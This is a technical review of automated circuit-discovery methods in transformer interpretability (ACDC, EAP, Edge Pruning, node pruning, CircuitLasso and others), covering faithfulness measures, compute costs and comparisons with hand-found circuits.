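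Rounding may also cause some of the shared error. Every exact effect is measured as a difference from the same unpatched run, so a rounding error in that run would shift all the effects equally, and a median shift would correct for it. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the final stage of the reference runs at higher precision, the gains in Gemma 2 9B fell to between 10% and 23%.

The method can also use exact measurements on some prompts to correct a head's average estimated effect over others, if the head's estimate is usually wrong in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 1,600 exact measurements spread over 50 prompts and another 100 prompts for evaluation. The error in the average effects fell by 75% to 79% on factual completion. They found no clear gain on subject-verb agreement, and on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B the error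 rose by 52%. They had measured mainly the heads with large estimates on each prompt, and a head's errors on those prompts may differ from its errors on others.

The earlier measurements can also help to decide which heads to check on each new prompt, but this is rarely worth the extra compute. Over a projected 10,000 prompts, with 16 checks per prompt, it reduced the error on IOI by 12% in Qwen3-8B but increased it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with using the same total compute to check the heads with the largest estimates. At 100 prompts, which is more typical in this research, checking the largest estimates was better in every case. Correcting average effects, where it helped at all, also needed about 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the extra compute it used.

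All these comparisons involve patching one component at a time. Zhang and colleagues concede that a low error in estimating these effects does not imply that a circuit is faithful when many components change together. The joint effect of several components need not equal the sum of their individual effects, so even perfect single-component measurements can't establish faithfulness, which has to be tested by changing all the components in the same run.

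## Faster circuit searches tested by removing the rest of the model

Researchers test whether a circuit is faithful by ablating every edge outside it in a single run and comparing the output with the intact model's. This takes only a few runs per prompt, but finding a circuit worth testing takes far more, and several methods try to shorten the search.

### Sufficiency, necessity and size

The comparison usually uses KL divergence. With p for the probability that the intact model gives to each possible next token and q for the circuit's,

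KL = Σ p log(p/q)

If the model is certain of "Mary" and the circuit is evenly split between "Mary" and "John", this is log 2, or about 0.69. The same divergence can be large for one task and small for another, so Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, rescales it:

f = 1 − KL/KL_cut

KL_cut is the divergence when every edge is ablated. If KL_cut is 2.0 and the circuit's divergence is 0.2, the circuit's faithfulness f is 0.9.

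A high score shows that the circuit is sufficient, meaning that its edges can reproduce the output while all other edges carry values from the counterfactual prompt. Those values still contain the information the two prompts share, so in the Mary-and-John task (IOI) the circuit only has to determine which name comes next.

To test whether a circuit is necessary, researchers do the opposite ablation, giving the circuit's own edges counterfactual values and leaving the rest of the model intact. Suppose heads A and B can each supply the right name. A circuit containing only A is sufficient but fails the necessity test, because B still supplies the name when A is ablated. A circuit containing A, B and 500 irrelevant edges passes both tests. So does the whole model, which is why a faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size.

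The choice of test prompts also matters. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier researchers tested circuits on the same examples they had used to find them. Bhaskar and colleagues split their own data into training, validation and test sets.

### Testing edges one at a time

ACDC, the search by Conmy and colleagues, begins with the full graph and works back from the output. At each edge it does the following:

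1. Ablate the edge, along with all those already removed, and run the model.
2. Measure how much the divergence from the intact model has increased.
3. If the increase is below a set threshold, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, restore it.

ACDC keeps earlier removals in place as it tests each edge, so it can deal with some of the redundancy that misleads single-edge measurements. Suppose heads A and B can each compensate for the loss of the other. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A because B compensates, then keeps B because nothing can compensate any more. If it tested B first, it would keep A instead, so the circuit depends on the order of the search. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each edge with all the others intact, so it could give both heads a low score and leave both out of the circuit.

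Khadka ran ACDC on ten behaviours of GPT-2 small and counted between 3,401 and 19,940 forward passes for each. That is fewer than one pass per edge, presumably because a component with no remaining path to the output needs no further tests. When Bhaskar and colleagues ran ACDC on one Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU, it took 18,783 seconds (more than five hours) with 200 IOI examples and more than eleven hours with 400.

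### Training a mask over all edges

Edge Pruning, the method that Bhaskar and colleagues propose, gives each edge from component j to component i a number zⱼᵢ between 0 and 1. With yⱼ for the output of j on the original prompt and ỹⱼ for its output on the counterfactual one, component i receives

Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ]

The value z ranges from 0, where an edge is fully ablated, to 1, where it is fully present, and the values in between let gradient descent adjust all the edges together. Components in an ordinary transformer read one shared sum of earlier outputs, but here each component reads its own mixture of them. The program has to store every earlier output separately, which takes more memory.

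For GPT-2 small, the search runs as follows:

1. Freeze the model's weights, so that only the masks can change.
2. Run the masked model on a batch of 32 prompt pairs.
3. Compute the KL divergence from the intact model and add the penalty λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)², where s is the fraction of edges removed and t is the target.
4. Adjust the masks to reduce the total, and adjust λ₁ and λ₂ to keep up the pressure towards the target.
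5. Repeat for 3,000 steps, raising the target over the first 2,500.
6. Round every mask to 0 or 1.

Rounding would damage a circuit that relied on many half-open edges. The method therefore adds random noise to the masks during training and clips the results so that most become exactly 0 or 1. Each component also has its own mask, which can close all its outgoing edges at once. Without these extra masks, the search had trouble removing enough edges.

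ACDC needs more runs as the number of edges grows, whereas each step of Edge Pruning updates every mask. The table shows Bhaskar and colleagues' measurements on IOI, where each method removed about 96.6% of the edges.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 400 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | 0.88 | 40,759 s | not run | not run |
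| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.66 | 43 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.22 | 2,931 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Edge Pruning took about a seventh of ACDC's time with 200 examples and a fourteenth with 400, and its circuits were much closer to the model. Its circuit with 98.8% of the edges removed was as faithful as ACDC's with 96.8% removed, so it kept fewer than half as many edges. The advantage was smaller on a version of IOI with a single sentence template and on a task that requires choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that simpler tasks are easier for the other methods to approximate.

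The 100,000-example column isn't a fair comparison of EAP's and Edge Pruning's speed. EAP took about 0.12 seconds per example and Edge Pruning about 0.03, although Edge Pruning has at least as much to compute for each. The difference probably comes from the implementations, for instance how many examples each processes at once. EAP also didn't need so many examples, since its circuits didn't improve with more data.

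### How independent the mask's test is

Bhaskar and colleagues trained the IOI masks on 200 examples and tested the circuits on 36,084 others. The low divergence on these shows that the masks generalized beyond the training examples. But all the examples come from the same 30 sentence templates, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of sentences.

The test measures KL divergence, which Edge Pruning's search also minimised, using the same kind of counterfactual ablation. This gives Edge Pruning an advantage over EAP, which in its plain form cannot use KL divergence to rank edges. Edge Pruning's circuits also did best on all four tasks when measured by how far they scored the right answer above wrong ones. The masks were not trained on this second measure, but it is calculated from the same ablated runs.

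A more independent check compares the circuit with the intact model. Bhaskar and colleagues ablated each edge of a circuit, first in the circuit and then in the full model, and measured how much the output changed each time. In the four circuits they examined, one for each task, the two effects were almost proportional, and every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. Some edges mattered only to the circuit, possibly because the full model has backups that the circuit lacks. The check covers only the edges that the search kept, so it can't reveal an important edge that the search wrongly removed.

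Different circuits can match the model's output well. Twelve runs with different random starting points gave circuits of similar size and divergence, but two circuits usually shared only 50% to 70% of the edges found in at least one of them. If that overlap is 60% and the circuits are the same size, each shares three quarters of its edges with the other.

### A model of 13 billion parameters

Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The model's task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They searched for one circuit using prompts with an instruction and another using prompts with three worked examples.

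| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Same answer as model, instruction | Accuracy, worked examples | Same answer as model, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 100% | 89.25% | 100% |
| Found with the instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 90.00% | 74.50% | 79.00% |
| Found with worked examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 84.50% | 87.25% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 79.75% | 68.25% | 72.50% |

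Each circuit comes within three percentage points of the model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt. But the instruction circuit gives a different answer from the model on 10% of the prompts. In some of these cases the circuit is probably right and the model wrong, which offsets the circuit's new errors when accuracy is calculated. Agreement with the model's answers is so a better measure of fidelity than accuracy. Each circuit also does worse on the other kind of prompt, although the 653 shared edges alone still do better than guessing.

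Each Edge Pruning search on CodeLlama-13B took about 35 hours on 32 H100s, or 1,120 GPU-hours. The speedup over ACDC is only an estimate at this scale, because nobody ran ACDC on this model. CodeLlama-13B has about 119 times as many edges as GPT-2 small. ACDC would need about 26 days for 200 examples even if each run took no longer than in GPT-2 small, and the runs would take much longer. Edge Pruning is therefore almost certainly faster, but we don't know whether ACDC would have found a better or worse circuit. A circuit of this size is also hard to understand. Bhaskar and colleagues offered an explanation for only a small part of it, which they had not yet tested.

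### Filtering edges before pruning

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) combines EAP with Edge Pruning. The method, HAP, first scores all edges with EAP and masks the lowest-scoring ones. It then uses the remaining scores to set the starting values of Edge Pruning's masks, and trains the masks as before.

Removing about 94% of edges from GPT-2 small on IOI took 2,921 seconds with Edge Pruning and 1,579 with HAP, 46% less on the same type of GPU. Edge Pruning's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.190 and a logit difference of 3.48, compared with 0.188 and 3.42 for HAP's. EAP alone took four seconds, but its circuit had a lower logit difference of 3.13. The test used the same number of unseen prompts as Bhaskar and colleagues' test and has the same limits, because HAP's pruning stage also minimises KL divergence.

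The filter has to keep even edges with fairly low scores. In IOI, certain heads stop later heads from copying the name of the giver. EAP gives some of these heads low scores because each contributes little when the others are intact, so removing most of the edges by EAP score removes these heads too. Gu and colleagues set the threshold very low, and the filter kept all four of the heads they checked. They had not tuned the threshold, and they tested only one task and one model. On a task where EAP is less accurate, the same threshold might remove edges that the circuit needs.

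### Masks for components and neurons

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) puts masks on components instead of edges. A mask can cover a whole attention or MLP block, one head or one neuron, and masking out a block also masks out everything inside it. GPT-2 small needs only 55,465 masks across all these levels. Each mask mixes a component's own original and counterfactual outputs, so all later components can receive the same sum and the program doesn't have to store every output separately.

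The masks train on the loss

(1 − λ)(KL + max(0, m − d)) + λN

where d is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, m is the margin by which the right answer should win, and N is the expected number of components kept. A higher λ gives a smaller circuit.

Haider and colleagues report a peak memory of 6.3 GB for their search, compared with 33.4 GB for Edge Pruning and 72.8 GB for EAP. EAP's figure is high because they loaded the whole dataset as one batch, and smaller batches would need less memory. Their search took 350 seconds. The times they give for EAP and Edge Pruning, 21 and 2,756 seconds, are identical to those in Bhaskar and colleagues' table and probably come from there. If so, the comparison combines timings from different machines. Haider and colleagues mainly used an older GPU, the A100, so the real saving may be larger.

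They tested the circuits on 1,000 unseen prompts for IOI and for greater-than (completing a year) and on 378 for pronouns. The table compares these circuits with Edge Pruning's. The task score is the logit difference for IOI and pronouns, and a probability difference for greater-than.

| Task | Method | Heads removed | Edges removed | KL | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Edge Pruning | 43% | 94.8% | 0.169 | 3.62 |
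| IOI | Node pruning | 76% | 93.7% | 0.466 | 5.01 |
| Pronouns | Edge Pruning | 72% | 98.9% | 0.070 | 3.98 |
| Pronouns | Node pruning | 78% | 94.7% | 0.337 | 4.74 |
| Greater-than | Edge Pruning | 75% | 98.8% | 0.044 | 0.395 |
| Greater-than | Node pruning | 94% | 99.2% | 0.048 | 0.371 |

A circuit can be very good at a task without being faithful to the model. Node pruning's circuits for IOI and pronouns favor the right answer more strongly, but their output distributions are further from the model's, probably because the loss has an extra term that rewards a correct answer whether or not the model is equally confident. In another node-pruning run on IOI, the logit difference reached 7.92 and the divergence 0.644.

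Which circuit is smaller depends on whether neurons or edges are counted. Node pruning also removed 60% to 91% of the MLP neurons, which Edge Pruning doesn't mask. But node pruning doesn't determine which of the remaining components communicate, so Haider and colleagues counted every possible edge between them. By this count, node pruning's IOI and pronoun circuits have more edges than Edge Pruning's. Running edge pruning on the remaining components cut the share of edges kept for IOI from 6.6% to 2.9% and took 1.3 GB of extra memory.

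The method also runs on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40 GB GPU, and it removed 91% of that model's attention heads for IOI. Haider and colleagues didn't run the older methods on this model because of the computation they require, so here too the relative saving is argued for but not measured.

### Routes from a single forward pass

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) describes a method that starts at the prediction and works back through the model, keeping only the edges that supply more than a set share of what each component receives. All the values come from one forward pass, without repeated ablation or training. The method also needs no counterfactual prompt, so researchers can use it on any text. Bhaskar and colleagues cite it for finding components of Llama 2 7B that specialise in particular domains.

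The method clearly needs fewer model runs, but it measures something different from the effect of an ablation. An edge may supply much of a component's input and still have no effect on the output, if later layers don't use that part. Checking whether the remaining routes are sufficient therefore requires a separate test that ablates the rest of the model.

### Learning a search that works for new behaviours

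All the searches above start afresh for each behaviour. Khadka instead used reinforcement learning to train a neural network, called a policy, that decides which edges to remove next and can be used again. Before each search, EAP-IG (a multi-step version of EAP) picks 3,000 candidate edges in GPT-2 small. The policy then repeats these steps:

1. Look at each candidate's EAP-IG score and position, which edges remain, and the current faithfulness f.
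2. Remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all of one component's outgoing edges, or stop.
3. After a removal, run the model once to measure the new f.

During training, the reward for each step is the change in

w(1 − k/3000) − λ max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left and τ is the target faithfulness. Removing edges raises the first term, and the large penalty λ applies only when f falls below the target. Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours (four versions each of IOI, greater-than and completing Python documentation) and then applied it to seven others, with twenty prompt pairs for each behaviour.

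Without further training, the policy found circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges for the new behaviours. Brief extra training on each behaviour made all the circuits smaller and most of them more faithful. The table compares some of the results with ACDC and with circuits built directly from EAP-IG scores, with faithfulness in brackets. The policy's results for the last three behaviours are from after the extra training.

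| Behaviour | ACDC edges | ACDC passes | EAP-IG edges | Policy edges | Policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (0.90) | 11,918 | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) | 2,528 |
| Greater-than | 84 (0.94) | 4,383 | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) | 2,529 |
| Python documentation | 502 (0.94) | 19,940 | 2,000 (0.90) | 725 (0.89) | 2,448 |
| Pronouns | 67 (0.94) | 4,155 | 100 (0.98) | 390 (0.99) | 2,422 |
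| Syllogism with opposites | 155 (0.92) | 9,782 | 2,000 (0.90) | 700 (0.94) | 2,494 |
| Country and capital | 113 (0.72) | 5,171 | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) | 2,364 |

ACDC finds much smaller circuits, but they did not reach a faithfulness of 0.9 on countries and capitals at any of the three thresholds Khadka tried. EAP-IG does well when a behaviour depends on a few edges and badly when it depends on many.

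The pass counts for the policy exclude its training, which took about 600,000 passes. The policy used about 5,800 fewer passes than ACDC on average across the ten behaviours compared, so it would have to search for the circuits of more than 100 behaviours to save as many passes as its training used. The extra training for a new behaviour takes another 40,000 passes, more than ACDC needs for its whole search. Khadka therefore claims only that a network can learn a search procedure and apply it to new behaviours, not that this reduces total compute.

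The reward includes f, which is also the measure of success, so the scores are not independent of the method. Khadka also ran the policy sixteen times for each behaviour and kept the most faithful circuit. Two controls add some evidence. Ablating the circuits found without extra training reduced f to between −0.05 and 0.04, so the circuits were necessary as a whole. Random circuits of equal size scored 0.00, but they are easy to beat because a few hundred random edges are unlikely to form many complete paths through the model.

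A harder test compares each circuit with one made from the same number of top-ranked EAP-IG edges. The policy's circuits were at least as faithful on nine of the ten behaviours. Between 30% and 50% of their edges came from lower in the ranking, and removing these edges usually reduced faithfulness, so the policy had learned something that the EAP-IG scores alone did not provide.

### A very small circuit and a failed shortcut

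What a circuit does can remain unclear even if it scores far higher than random circuits. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied how GPT-Neo-125M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, continues memorised Wikipedia passages. Their paired prompts were identical except for the last token, which either followed the memorised passage or led away from it. Using EAP-IG, they found a circuit of just 14 edges with a faithfulness of at least 0.98, while random circuits scored close to zero.

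Lasy and colleagues were sceptical of such a small circuit, so they tested it further. Its score fell to 0.41 on a related task, where the model is about to start reciting a passage. It also did poorly when they ablated the other edges with zeros or averages. The paired prompts differ only in their last token, so the 14 edges may do little more than carry that token's identity to the output. The smallest circuit that passed grew to 78 edges when they measured the logit of the memorised token instead of how often it ranked first.

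*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied why seven language models with up to seven billion parameters make mistakes when closing parentheses in code. After "print(str(str(454", for example, the model has to produce three closing parentheses. In preliminary experiments, EAP and similar fast approximations did not yield reasonably faithful circuits, so the team used exact activation patching instead, with counterfactual prompts that contained an extra opening parenthesis.

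They don't explain why the estimates failed, but their other results suggest a reason. Many heads and neurons contributed to each prediction, and most promoted wrong answers along with the right one. Khadka's results also show EAP-IG performing poorly when a behaviour is spread over many edges. The failure came from preliminary experiments, so it is a reason for caution on this task but doesn't show how the approximations compare in general.

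To make exact patching feasible, Rai and colleagues tested only attention heads and kept every MLP block in the circuit. CodeLlama-7B has 1,024 heads, so testing each one on the 350 training prompts for one number of parentheses takes about 358,000 patched runs. They counted a circuit as faithful if it preserved, on average, 90% of the counterfactual prompt's effect on the right answer's normalised logit. Keeping all the MLP blocks makes this threshold easier to reach, so the score is not comparable with that of a circuit found by a search that could remove them.

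## Comparing results with circuits known in advance

Many searches try to optimise the results of the same kind of ablated run that produces a faithfulness score. If researchers already know which parts of a model produce a behaviour, they can instead check whether a fast method finds those parts. For a few behaviours of models trained on ordinary text, researchers have worked out the circuit by hand through patching experiments, though these circuits may be incomplete or wrong. In other cases, they build a small model around a chosen circuit, so they know the circuit for certain, but the model may be unlike those trained on ordinary text.

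### Scoring a recovered circuit

Take a model with an input I, two heads A and B, and an output O. A comes before B, so there are six possible edges. Suppose the reference circuit is the chain I→A→B→O and a method gives the edges these scores:

| Edge | Score | In the reference |
|---|---|---|
| B→O | 0.9 | yes |
| I→A | 0.8 | yes |
| A→O | 0.6 | no |
| I→B | 0.5 | no |
| A→B | 0.4 | yes |
| I→O | 0.1 | no |

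With a cutoff of 0.45, the method reports the first four edges. Precision is the share of reported edges that belong to the reference, here 2/4. Recall is the share of reference edges that the method reports, here 2/3. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of edges one must add to or remove from the reported circuit to get the reference. Here it is 3, for two spurious edges and one missing edge. An empty circuit would also have an SHD of 3, so the SHD is hard to interpret without the size of the reference.

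All three measures depend on the cutoff. An ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every cutoff. The false positive rate is the share of edges outside the reference that the method reports. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a random reference edge scores higher than a random edge outside the reference. In the example, this holds for seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUC of about 0.5.

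In a large model, a method can have a high AUC and still include many wrong edges. Suppose the reference circuit has 100 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. A method that finds all 100 with a false positive rate of 1% also includes about 324 spurious edges, so about three quarters of the edges in its circuit are wrong.

### EAP and ACDC on hand-found circuits

Syed and colleagues compared EAP, which estimates the effect of edges from gradients, with ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, on three circuits that had been found by hand. Two were in GPT-2 small, for the Mary-and-John task (IOI) and the greater-than task, and the third was for completing Python documentation in a four-layer model. EAP had the highest AUC on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the other. EAP needs three passes per prompt pair, while ACDC needs thousands. On the documentation task, running ACDC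 on only the edges that EAP had kept recovered the circuit better than EAP alone, so Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC.

A later comparison in *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) favours ACDC. With task scores such as the logit difference, ACDC's AUC was 0.97 on IOI, against 0.70 for EAP, and 0.94 on documentation, against 0.83. EAP was slightly ahead on greater-than, with 0.89 against 0.87. It is unclear why the two papers differ. *PAHQ* may have used a different version of EAP or a different test from Syed and colleagues, since it also lists EAP results for KL divergence, and plain EAP gives every edge a score of zero with that measure.

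Bhaskar and colleagues compared how well Edge Pruning, which trains a mask over all edges, and ACDC recover the important components found by manual analyses. They compared components because the manual analyses had not identified the edges between them. They counted a component as recovered if the circuit contained at least one of its edges. Edge Pruning's AUC was slightly higher than ACDC's on IOI and slightly lower on greater-than. These differences were much smaller than the differences in faithfulness on the same two tasks.

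### Contextual decomposition

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, use neither gradients nor a patched run for each edge. Their method splits each activation into β, the part that comes from a chosen source component, and γ, the rest. At the source, γ is usually the component's average activation and β the deviation from it. A set of rules then carries both parts forward through the model. For a linear layer with weights W and bias b, the rule is

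β′ = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

γ′ = Wγ + b · |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

With W = 2, β = 3, γ = 1 and b = 4, the bias splits three to one, giving β′ = 9 and γ′ = 3. They sum to 12, the layer's real output for an input of 4.

In an attention head, the query and the key each have a β part and a γ part. The product of the two β parts is the source's share of the attention score, and the rest of the score goes to γ. The softmax of the source's scores alone gives its share of the attention weights, and multiplying these weights by the β part of the values gives its share of the head's output. The search computes these contributions recursively through the model and prunes the components that contribute little.

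Hsu and colleagues describe these equations as free of approximation. The two parts always add up to the real activation, but the split between them is a matter of convention. Suppose the query is 3, of which 2 comes from the source, and the key is 4, of which 3 comes from the source. Without the usual scaling, the attention score is 3 × 4 = 12, and the method counts 2 × 3 = 6 of that as the source's part. Removing the source's part from both the query and the key would leave 1 × 1 = 1, so its actual effect on the score is 11.

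Another mismatch arises when the source affects only the values. Its share of every attention score is then zero, so the softmax gives all visible tokens equal weight. With ten visible tokens, the method weights each value by 0.1, even if the head actually weights one of them by 0.9.

Despite this, the method ranked heads well on the same three tasks. Hsu and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.97 for recovering the heads in the hand-found circuits. Because this AUC is for heads, it is not comparable with an AUC for edges. The method took seconds, while ACDC often took hours. EAP was about as fast and slightly less accurate on IOI and greater-than. The method can also score a head separately at each token position, which would take ACDC too long to be practical.

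### ACDC at lower precision

PAHQ speeds up each of ACDC's runs instead of reducing their number. A model's numbers usually take 32 or 16 bits each, and 8-bit numbers use less memory and are faster to process. But ACDC depends on small differences that rounding can erase. The 8-bit format that Wang, Yang and colleagues tested has one sign bit, four exponent bits and three bits for the digits. They give its smallest step as 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016, while ACDC's threshold for keeping an edge can be as low as 0.001.

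Rounding also loses small changes when the model adds them to large numbers. Between 8 and 16, the format can represent only whole numbers, so 8 + 0.4 becomes 8. If patching an edge adds 0.4 to a residual stream value of 8, the change disappears, and ACDC wrongly treats the edge as unimportant.

PAHQ uses high precision only where the current test needs it. For each edge, it computes the attention head at the sending end with 32 bits, the other heads with 8, and everything outside the attention heads with 16. ACDC tests edges in a known order, so the program can load the next head's 32-bit weights during the current run. The table gives the AUC with task scores, and the time and memory for IOI in GPT-2 small.

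| Method | AUC, IOI | AUC, greater-than | AUC, documentation | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, 32 bits | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 99 min | 6.23 GB |
| ACDC, 8 bits throughout | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 28 min | 4.15 GB |
| ACDC with PAHQ | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 21 min | 4.24 GB |

With 8 bits throughout, ACDC's accuracy was close to chance. PAHQ recovered most of the lost accuracy and took about a fifth of ordinary ACDC's time. Much of this speedup comes from overlapping loading with computation. Without the overlap, PAHQ took 94 minutes, hardly less than ordinary ACDC. PAHQ would help EAP less, because EAP scores many edges in one backward pass and would need high precision for all of them.

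PAHQ is meant to give the same result as ACDC at full precision, but similar AUCs don't show that it does, because two circuits can match a hand-found reference equally well and still differ. Comparing the edges kept at each precision would test this more directly.

### The right heads in an unfaithful circuit

Hanna and colleagues argue that overlap with a reference circuit is no substitute for faithfulness. In the small graph above, for example, the method's circuit contains both heads, so it recovers every component, but it lacks the edge from A to B. The circuit therefore fails if B can work only with A's output.

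To compare tasks with different scores, Hanna and colleagues normalise faithfulness as

(m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's score, b is the whole model's score on the original prompts and b′ its score on the counterfactual ones. A circuit at 0 does no better than the model does on the counterfactual prompts, and a circuit at 1 does as well as the whole model on the original ones. They looked for circuits that contain 1% to 2% of GPT-2 small's edges and score at least 0.85. The circuits from EAP and from EAP-IG, their multi-step version of it, both had a high overlap in components with the hand-found references, but EAP-IG's were more faithful on many of the six tasks.

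Wang, Yang and colleagues say that EAP's low AUC on IOI agrees with Hanna and colleagues' results. But Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's circuits were less faithful than EAP-IG's despite a high overlap in components, which is a different problem from failing to recover the reference circuit.

A faithful circuit can also have low overlap with the reference circuit. Edge Pruning produced equally faithful circuits from different random starts, but they typically shared only about three quarters of their edges. If one matched the reference exactly, another would have a precision and recall of about 75%.

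The reference circuit may itself be wrong. Bhaskar and colleagues note that manual analyses also test one ablation at a time and can miss interactions between components. If a fast method found a real backup head that was missing from the reference, its measured precision would fall. Syed and colleagues point out that overlap also can't show how well a method works on behaviours that nobody has analysed yet. Researchers most need a fast method for those behaviours.

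### Models built around a circuit

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programming language, RASP, has operations that correspond to what attention heads and MLP blocks can do, so each step of the program has a known place in the model. One example program outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are x. For the input "x a x x", it gives 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The compiled model can mark each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, then use an attention head to average the marks so far.

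Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on this two-layer model and on a three-layer one that reverses lists, and it recovered both circuits with no wrong or missing edges. The settings needed some tuning for the list-reversing model, because it was easy to remove too many or too few edges. They solved this by training for 6,000 steps instead of the 720 used for the other model, and the longer run still took under five minutes. Researchers studying an unfamiliar behaviour have no reference circuit to check their settings against.

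Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues released InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers that are instead trained by gradient descent to implement chosen circuits. Training swaps activations between inputs and rewards the model when its output changes as it should if the model were using the chosen circuit. It also penalises any effect from components outside the circuit. The weights are therefore more like those of an ordinary model, but the researchers still know which components matter.

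This last penalty also makes the models unusual. GPT-2 small has backup heads and components with small effects on many tasks, whereas InterpBench's training suppresses such effects. The circuits are also tiny, with two to eight edges in the 16 main synthetic models.

### A regression instead of interventions

CircuitLasso, a method by Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, looks for circuits without intervening in the model at all. It works as follows:

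1. Run the model once on every original and counterfactual prompt, save the activations at the chosen locations and average them over the tokens.
2. For each location, fit a linear regression that predicts its activations from those at all earlier locations.
3. Penalise large coefficients, so that most of them become zero.
4. Treat the remaining coefficients as edges.

With the activations in a matrix X, one column per prompt, the method minimises

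‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

where A[i, j] is the coefficient for predicting component j from component i, and ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Statisticians call a regression with this penalty a lasso. Later components can't affect earlier ones, so the method fixes those coefficients at zero. It needs no backward pass, but the work for the regression grows with the square of the number of locations. By Yin and colleagues' calculation, it is certain to be faster than EAP-IG only if the prompts are long enough, and the required length rises with the number of locations.

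They compared the methods on the 16 synthetic InterpBench models and on one that performs indirect object identification (IOI). Precision and recall cover only the synthetic models. The last row gives the distance for a method that never reports an edge.

| Method | Seconds per model | SHD, all 17 | SHD, 16 synthetic | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 33.7 | 3.61 | 3.08 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
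| EAP-IG | 49.1 | 2.98 | 2.19 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| CircuitLasso | 16.3 | 3.16 | 2.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | about 60 | 2.84 | 2.06 | not given | not given |
| No edges | – | – | 3.31 | – | 0 |

Yin and colleagues say CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-IG and takes a third of the time. On 12 of the 16 synthetic models, the two methods have the same average distance from the reference. On the other four, EAP-IG is closer, and in three of these CircuitLasso finds none of the true edges. The nonlinear version is slightly more accurate than either but is the slowest of the three.

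None of the methods does very well. An empty circuit would have, on average, only 0.23 more edge errors than EAP's and about one more than CircuitLasso's. Many of the circuits have just two edges, of which EAP-IG and CircuitLasso usually find one. On one model with eight edges, both missed six and added five spurious ones, making 11 errors where an empty circuit would have made eight. Small circuits are therefore not always easy to recover, even when they are built in and the errors can't be due to a faulty human analysis.

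The averages also imply a different ranking on the IOI model. If they weight all 17 models equally, EAP's circuit for the IOI model was about 12 edges from the reference, while the other methods' circuits were 15 or 16 edges away. This is only one model, but its behaviour is the closest to those that researchers study in real models.

### What observed activations can't show

A regression can show that one activation predicts another, but not that changing the first would change the second. Suppose head A sends the same signal to B and to C, and B sends nothing to C. B's activation then varies with A's on every prompt, so A and B predict C equally well, and the regression may report an edge from B to C. Adding more prompts wouldn't help as long as A and B always vary together, but patching B would show that C doesn't change.

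The linear version can also miss real causes. If A and B are independent, each is 1 or −1 equally often, and C is their product, then C is uncorrelated with both. The regression therefore finds no edge, even though changing the sign of either input changes the sign of C. The nonlinear version could in principle detect this.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficients are not causal effects and use them only to rank dependencies. The order of computation determines the direction of any edge, but not whether the edge exists. Activations that the regression leaves out can also create a false link between two that it includes.

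They developed the method mainly for SAE features, which are too numerous for most interventions. They applied it to GPT-2 small on 8,551 sentences, some grammatical and some not, using SAEs with 32,768 features per layer, so two neighbouring layers have over a billion possible edges between them. There are also far more features than sentences, so without the penalty many different sets of coefficients would fit equally well. One link they found connects a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words ending in "-self". They call this link spurious and suggest that it appears because the two kinds of words often occur in the same sentence.

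When tested by ablating features in GPT-2 itself, the feature circuits were about as faithful as those from SHIFT, a method based on interventions. Individual edges were tested by removing coefficients from the regression, not connections from GPT-2, so that test shows which edges matter to the regression's own predictions.

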